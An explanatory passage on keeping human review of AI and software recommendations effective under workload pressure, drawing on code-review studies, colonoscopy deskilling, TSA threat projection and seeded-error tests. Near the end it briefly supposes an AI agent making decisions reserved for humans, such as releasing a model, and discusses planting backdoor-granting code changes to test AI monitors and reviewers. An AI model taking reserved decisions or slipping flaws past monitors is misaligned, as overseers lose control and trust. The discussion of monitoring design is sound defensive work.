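Faster review does not always lead to visibly worse results. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. They examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

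The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This closely matches what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for an overloaded superior, whose total effort stays the same as the number of files grows. Reviewers were probably not getting lazier. Because there were more of them, the total number of pull requests with a written human comment rose, but much more slowly than the amount of code.

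The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. It should have risen if careless approvals had let through many more bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The result has several possible explanations. Automated review may have caught what people no longer looked for. The human review that disappeared may never have caught much, in which case the company lost little by dropping it. Or the damage may not show up in reverts, since a flaw can stay hidden for years or make the program harder to change without anyone undoing the original work. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually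 keen on AI and did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools.

Unlike our insurer, the company bears much of the loss when it ships bad code, because its own engineers have to fix it and its own customers complain. That gives it a reason to watch for trouble. Program changes are also often reversible. An insurer that halved its reviewers' time might also see no rise in reopened claims, but because refused claimants had given up.

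Evidence from open-source projects on how automation affects review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, but this gap vanished after adjusting for who had submitted the code. Among the most heavily automated contributors, however, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written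 code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two camps of programmers, one that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review code. That policy at least makes clear who is in control. A company that requires human approval but doubles each reviewer's load may have less control than it believes.

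### When reviewers lose the skill

Pressure for speed can also weaken reviewers' skills. A reviewer who rarely judges a case by herself may become worse at it, and she will then catch fewer errors even when she has enough time.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors then did some examinations with the software and some without. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later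 ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Other things may have changed at the same time. Patients were not assigned at random, and the later ones may have had fewer growths to find. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of examinations even with AI, below their earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so this lower rate hints at a change in the patients or the working conditions. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period against 795 in the earlier one, and tired doctors may miss more. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill, but it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the software to mark a growth.

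The study also measured how doctors performed without the software, not how well they caught its mistakes. A claims reviewer must be able to judge a claim herself if the software fails and to notice when its recommendation is wrong, which requires some idea of the right answer.

If the loss of skill is real, it also reduces the insurer's incentive to check. Suppose our reviewers' catch rate fell by the same proportion as the doctors' detection rate, from 80% to about 63%. At an error rate of 3%, a check would then save the insurer $3.79 instead of $4.80, but would still cost $4. The insurer would have a reason to stop checking even though the software had not improved, and if it did stop, its reviewers would get even less practice.

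## Can review be designed to stay effective under pressure?

An insurer that saves money by dropping a review step can also save money by weakening the safeguards meant to keep that step effective. A safeguard is therefore most useful if it helps reviewers catch errors and also leaves evidence when the insurer stops applying it properly.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers could record their own decision on a claim before the software shows them its recommendation. The software's figure then can't shape their first judgement, and the office can see how far they move afterwards. In the kitchen fire example, an auditor could work out from the reviewer's first and final figures that she had moved 80% of the way towards the software's. The EDPS suggests this order to detect automation bias when a decision isn't urgent.

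Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. An employer that chooses software by what its staff like would probably reject the most effective version.

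A later test suggests that forcing can make people more sceptical of AI advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In our office, the same effect would lead reviewers to catch more errors but also overturn more sound recommendations.

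The radiologists took no longer when they had to give their own reading before seeing the AI's, but they would have read the X-rays anyway. A claims reviewer who normally checks a recommendation would have to judge the claim from scratch, which is a different and longer job. If that takes 15 minutes per claim, the office would need about 42 reviewers instead of 20. With 20, it could require this for 100 randomly chosen claims a day, which would leave about 6.3 minutes for each of the others, down from 7.2.

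A hurried reviewer can defeat the remedy by entering "pay" on every file and changing it once the recommendation appears. But this leaves evidence, because her first entry will be the same whatever the claim.

### Giving reasons for agreement

Approving a recommendation is less work than rejecting it if reviewers have to explain only their rejections. The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they reject an output, but does not mention explanations for approvals. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that difference. At one minute per claim, giving reasons for 50 claims would take 50 minutes of each reviewer's six hours.

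The evidence for this is indirect and not very encouraging. In the coin-flip trial, most analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, so a written reason doesn't necessarily show independent thought. Our reviewer could paste in the software's rationale or have another program write one. It would be better to ask for something she can get only from the file and an auditor can check in seconds, such as the page where the plumber gives the cause of the leak.

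### Minimum times and maximum caseloads

A minimum review time would have ruled out refusals at 1.2 seconds each. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and extra time may not help much even when reviewers use it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues forced people searching for rare objects to answer more slowly, those people found no more of them.

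A single minimum review time also won't suit every decision. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A ten-minute minimum in our office would require 28 reviewers and might still be too short for a disputed death.

A cap on caseload, say 50 claims per reviewer per day, gives the office less reason to hurry reviewers. The rule must also specify what happens to claims above the cap. If they wait, claimants face delays because the insurer is understaffed. Requiring the insurer to pay any claim it hasn't reviewed within ten days would give it a financial reason to hire, though it might still hire people with little training and count each of them as a full reviewer.

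Caps matter most when work arrives suddenly. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged session records a week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident there that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at that rate. They propose that AI companies disclose how long it takes to flag an agent's action, to begin reviewing the flag and to fix the problem. A government could then see from a sudden rise in the total time that reviewers could no longer keep up.

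### Sending people fewer claims

The office could give reviewers only the claims most likely to need human review. Claude Code users approve nearly all small permission requests but reject many plans, so they seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. With 200 claims a day instead of 1,000, our reviewers would have 36 minutes for each.

Giving 200 of the day's 1,000 decisions a longer review can catch more errors than briefly reviewing them all, depending on who chooses the 200. Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors when they spend 7.2 minutes on each decision, and 80% when they spend 36 minutes. If they review all 1,000 briefly, they catch 15 of the day's 30 errors. They catch more by reviewing only 200 if those include at least 19 of the 30. A random 200 would include only about six, and reviewers would catch about five of them.

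Good selection also makes errors more common in the reviewers' pile, at nearly 10% of claims instead of 3%, which matters for their attention. But an office that wants to save money can shrink the pile by redefining which claims count as doubtful, and nobody will see the errors in the claims it no longer sends to reviewers. Letting reviewers choose their own cases is also risky. Some participants in the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

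### Looking again at approved claims

The office can find out which errors reviewers miss by having a second person judge a random sample of approved claims without seeing the first decision. This method uses real errors, so its results don't depend on anyone's idea of what an error looks like.

Re-examining a random sample of approved claims is slow, though. If reviewers catch 15 of 30 errors, about 1.5% of approved claims are still wrong. A random sample of 50 of these claims would contain no errors almost half the time, and finding none would not rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. The office would have to re-examine about 2,300 claims to estimate the 1.5% to within half a percentage point. At 36 minutes each, that would take one reviewer about 230 days.

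Sampling can also hide errors that affect a small group. The EDPS recommends using samples that represent different groups and sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An office that sampled only simple claims would get a misleadingly good result. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the claims itself.

### Why people miss rare errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports use these tests partly because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear.

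In an experiment by Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. It also affects professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, whose targets are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

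There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes people becoming less willing to report a target, deciding faster that there isn't one, and looking at fewer of the objects in each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people stop concentrating. Some of this is reasonable, since "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer. But it means that better software, by making errors rarer, can make reviewers worse at catching the ones that remain, even if they have plenty of time.

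The effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was giving people occasional bursts of trials with many targets and telling them how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Rewards may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although how often a target appeared had a stronger effect.

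These experiments all used images, so their results may not fully apply to reading claims. If they do, planting a few errors a day won't be enough to keep reviewers attentive. If the software gets only three of 1,000 claims wrong, a reviewer will see a real error about once every seven working days. Ten planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong recommendations to 1.3%, about as rare as the targets that Wolfe's participants missed 30% of the time. To reach 10%, the office would have to plant about 108 errors a day, and checking them would take reviewers a combined 13 hours a day.

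*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding catch trials, which are scans with known answers, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan. That is a demanding comparison, because a second reader already helps. Still, catch trials seem more promising for measuring review than for improving it.

### False threats on real bags

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a system called Threat Image Projection. While an officer looks at an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the system sometimes adds a picture of a gun or explosive that isn't there. The officer should identify it and call for a search of the bag. The system then shows her whether she was right.

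According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, airport security directors must check the scores every month, and any officer who scores below a secret target must take more training. TSA headquarters uses the results to adjust the pictures. It may replace a picture that nearly everyone spots, and it checks whether one that most people miss is unrealistically hard.

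The programme's design is close to what our insurance office needs, but it had large gaps in practice. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no scores at all. Some new X-ray machines could not run the software, so staff had switched the tests off for long periods. Older machines required someone to upload the scores by hand, and TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had done so. Nobody at headquarters analysed the scores for national trends in officers' performance. GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national performance, so the public had no figure for how often officers catch the false threats, even though the programme had been running for a long time.

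### What 25 out of 50 means

Suppose our office plants 50 wrong recommendations over a week and reviewers catch 25. The measured catch rate is 50%, but another 50 errors might have given a different result. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted. Here that is 0.50 ± 0.14, or roughly 36% to 64%. The office can't tell from this whether its reviewers catch well over half of the errors or not much more than a third. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many planted errors.

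| Errors planted, with half caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Reviewers' time at 7.2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 6 hours |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 24 hours |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 48 hours |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 120 hours |

Planting errors takes much less work than re-examining approved claims, because every planted error tests the reviewers, whereas most approved claims contain nothing to find. Spread over three months, 400 planted errors would take less than 1% of reviewers' time, though someone would also have to prepare them. Judging individual reviewers would require more planted errors. Fifty errors shared among 20 reviewers come to two or three each, which is far too few to assess any one of them.

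The office can combine the result with its ordinary records to estimate how many real errors reach claimants. Suppose reviewers also corrected 100 real errors over the same period, and a supervisor confirmed that the corrections were right. If reviewers catch half of all errors, the software made about 200, and about 100 reached claimants. If the catch rate is anywhere from 36% to 64%, between about 55 and 180 errors reached claimants.

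The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the office will overestimate its performance. The best source of realistic errors is probably the random re-examination of approved claims, which turns up mistakes that reviewers missed. The office could copy those mistakes into other files, but it should also include errors that reviewers caught, because using only missed ones would make the test too hard.

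The planted errors should also include both overpayments and wrongful refusals. The EDPS describes a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. Reviewers in our office might catch 80% of planted overpayments but only 30% of planted wrongful refusals, and an average of 55% would hide how often they miss the errors that matter most to claimants.

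Finally, the office must make sure a planted refusal never reaches a real person. It can use invented claimants, or closed claims whose correct outcome it already knows. If it alters the recommendation on a live claim, it needs a reliable way to reverse the decision when the reviewer approves the altered recommendation.

### When reviewers recognise the test

A planted claim may stand out because the claimant has no phone number, or because such claims always arrive on Monday mornings. Reviewers who notice will check those files carefully and approve the others with little scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues accept that, for this reason, seeded tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect problems in real claims.

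Besides projecting false threats, TSA tests officers by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff ran most of these tests, and many airports struggled to find testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Officers did worse against the contractor's testers, so the earlier results had probably overstated how well officers detected prohibited items. The gap between local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters discussed the findings with airport security directors and told them how to improve their own tests.

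TSA then changed the rules, as GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* describes. Local coordinators had to vary the day and time of tests and could no longer use testers who worked at the same airport. Teams managed by headquarters began repeating some of the local tests to check the results. But GAO reported in 2019 that a test coordinator standing at the checkpoint might still have warned officers that a test was under way. According to GAO, TSA later planned to give all covert testing of checkpoints and baggage to its separate inspection office.

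Managers can also choose what to test. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 tests planned for the next year involved those lanes. The programme's managers chose tests mainly by their own judgement of which procedures officers got wrong. Our office could similarly plant errors in simple windscreen claims while the software's real mistakes were in flood claims. It could also run its tests in quiet weeks, when reviewers have time to spare.

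So the claims department should not run the only test of its own reviewers. An internal audit team would be more independent, but it still works for the same insurer. A regulator could supply planted claims based on mistakes at several companies and rotate the people who prepare them, but it would need access to confidential files and enough knowledge of each insurer's policies to make the claims believable. A reasonable compromise is for the insurer to test often and for an outsider to repeat a sample of the tests, as TSA's contractor did, so that a large gap between the two results can serve as a warning.

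### Flawed proposals among reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues propose two ways to use seeded errors at AI companies. In the first, testers would plant flaws in agents' everyday work, such as a code change that gives attackers hidden access, and the company would report the share that both its monitoring software and its human reviewers missed.

This combined figure can hide weak human review. Suppose the software catches 95 of 100 planted flaws and people catch one of the other five. The company can report that it caught 96%, although its reviewers missed four of the five flaws that the software missed. To show this, it would need to publish the human figure separately.

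The second measure covers decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to release a model. The company would list these decisions, disclose any that an AI agent made anyway, and report how often staff override flawed proposals planted among the real ones. A low rate would suggest that staff are rubber-stamping proposals.

This is a good test of the right thing, but it will produce very few results, because a company might make only a few such decisions a year. If it plants one flawed proposal a year and the committee catches all five in five years, the true catch rate could still be as low as about 48%. Each test would also take up senior people's time, and they might well recognise a planted proposal because nobody had discussed it informally beforehand.

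Companies could get more cases to measure by planting flaws in the documents behind these decisions, for instance by leaving failed safety tests out of a summary. They should record whether the reviewer found the planted flaw, since a committee can reject a bad proposal for an unrelated reason. But planted flaws can't measure whether someone who spots a missing test would still find it hard to delay a profitable model.

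### A minimum catch rate

A final-decision rule could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors planted to test them, and limit what the software may do if they fall short. This would go further than the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias. Green wants this kind of test before launch, and the rule would repeat it while the system is in use.

Suppose reviewers must catch at least 60% of planted errors. With only 50 planted errors, an office whose true catch rate is exactly 60% would score below the minimum about 44% of the time. A regulator could avoid penalizing offices for chance results by acting only when the whole confidence interval lies below 60%, which with 50 errors means 23 catches or fewer. But this rule would miss an office with a true catch rate of 50% about two times in three. With 400 planted errors, it would identify that office about 98% of the time.

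A minimum catch rate would also need a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches every error. If reviewers meet the 60% minimum but also overturn one in ten correct recommendations, they introduce 97 errors a day while correcting 18.

The penalty could change the insurer's calculation. In the earlier example, the insurer could save up to $4,000 a day by dropping its checks. If it lost the use of its software and had to decide every claim from scratch, it would need 22 more reviewers at about $200 a day each, or $4,400 a day. Neglect would then be a bad bargain if the regulator was likely to notice it and the restriction lasted at least as long as the neglect had.

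But taking the software away could hurt claimants, because reviewers may be less accurate than the software, especially if they are out of practice. A safer first step would probably be to cut each reviewer's caseload and bar the insurer from automating anything new. If the catch rate stayed low, the regulator could stop the software from recommending refusals for the kinds of claim where reviewers missed the most errors.

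Parts of such a rule already exist. TSA officers who fall below the monthly target for detecting projected threats must take more training, and those who fail a covert test must do so before they return to screening. Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to them, or face sanctions. Both schemes impose consequences on the people or organisation being tested, but neither reduces what a machine may decide. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose the override figure, but they set no minimum.
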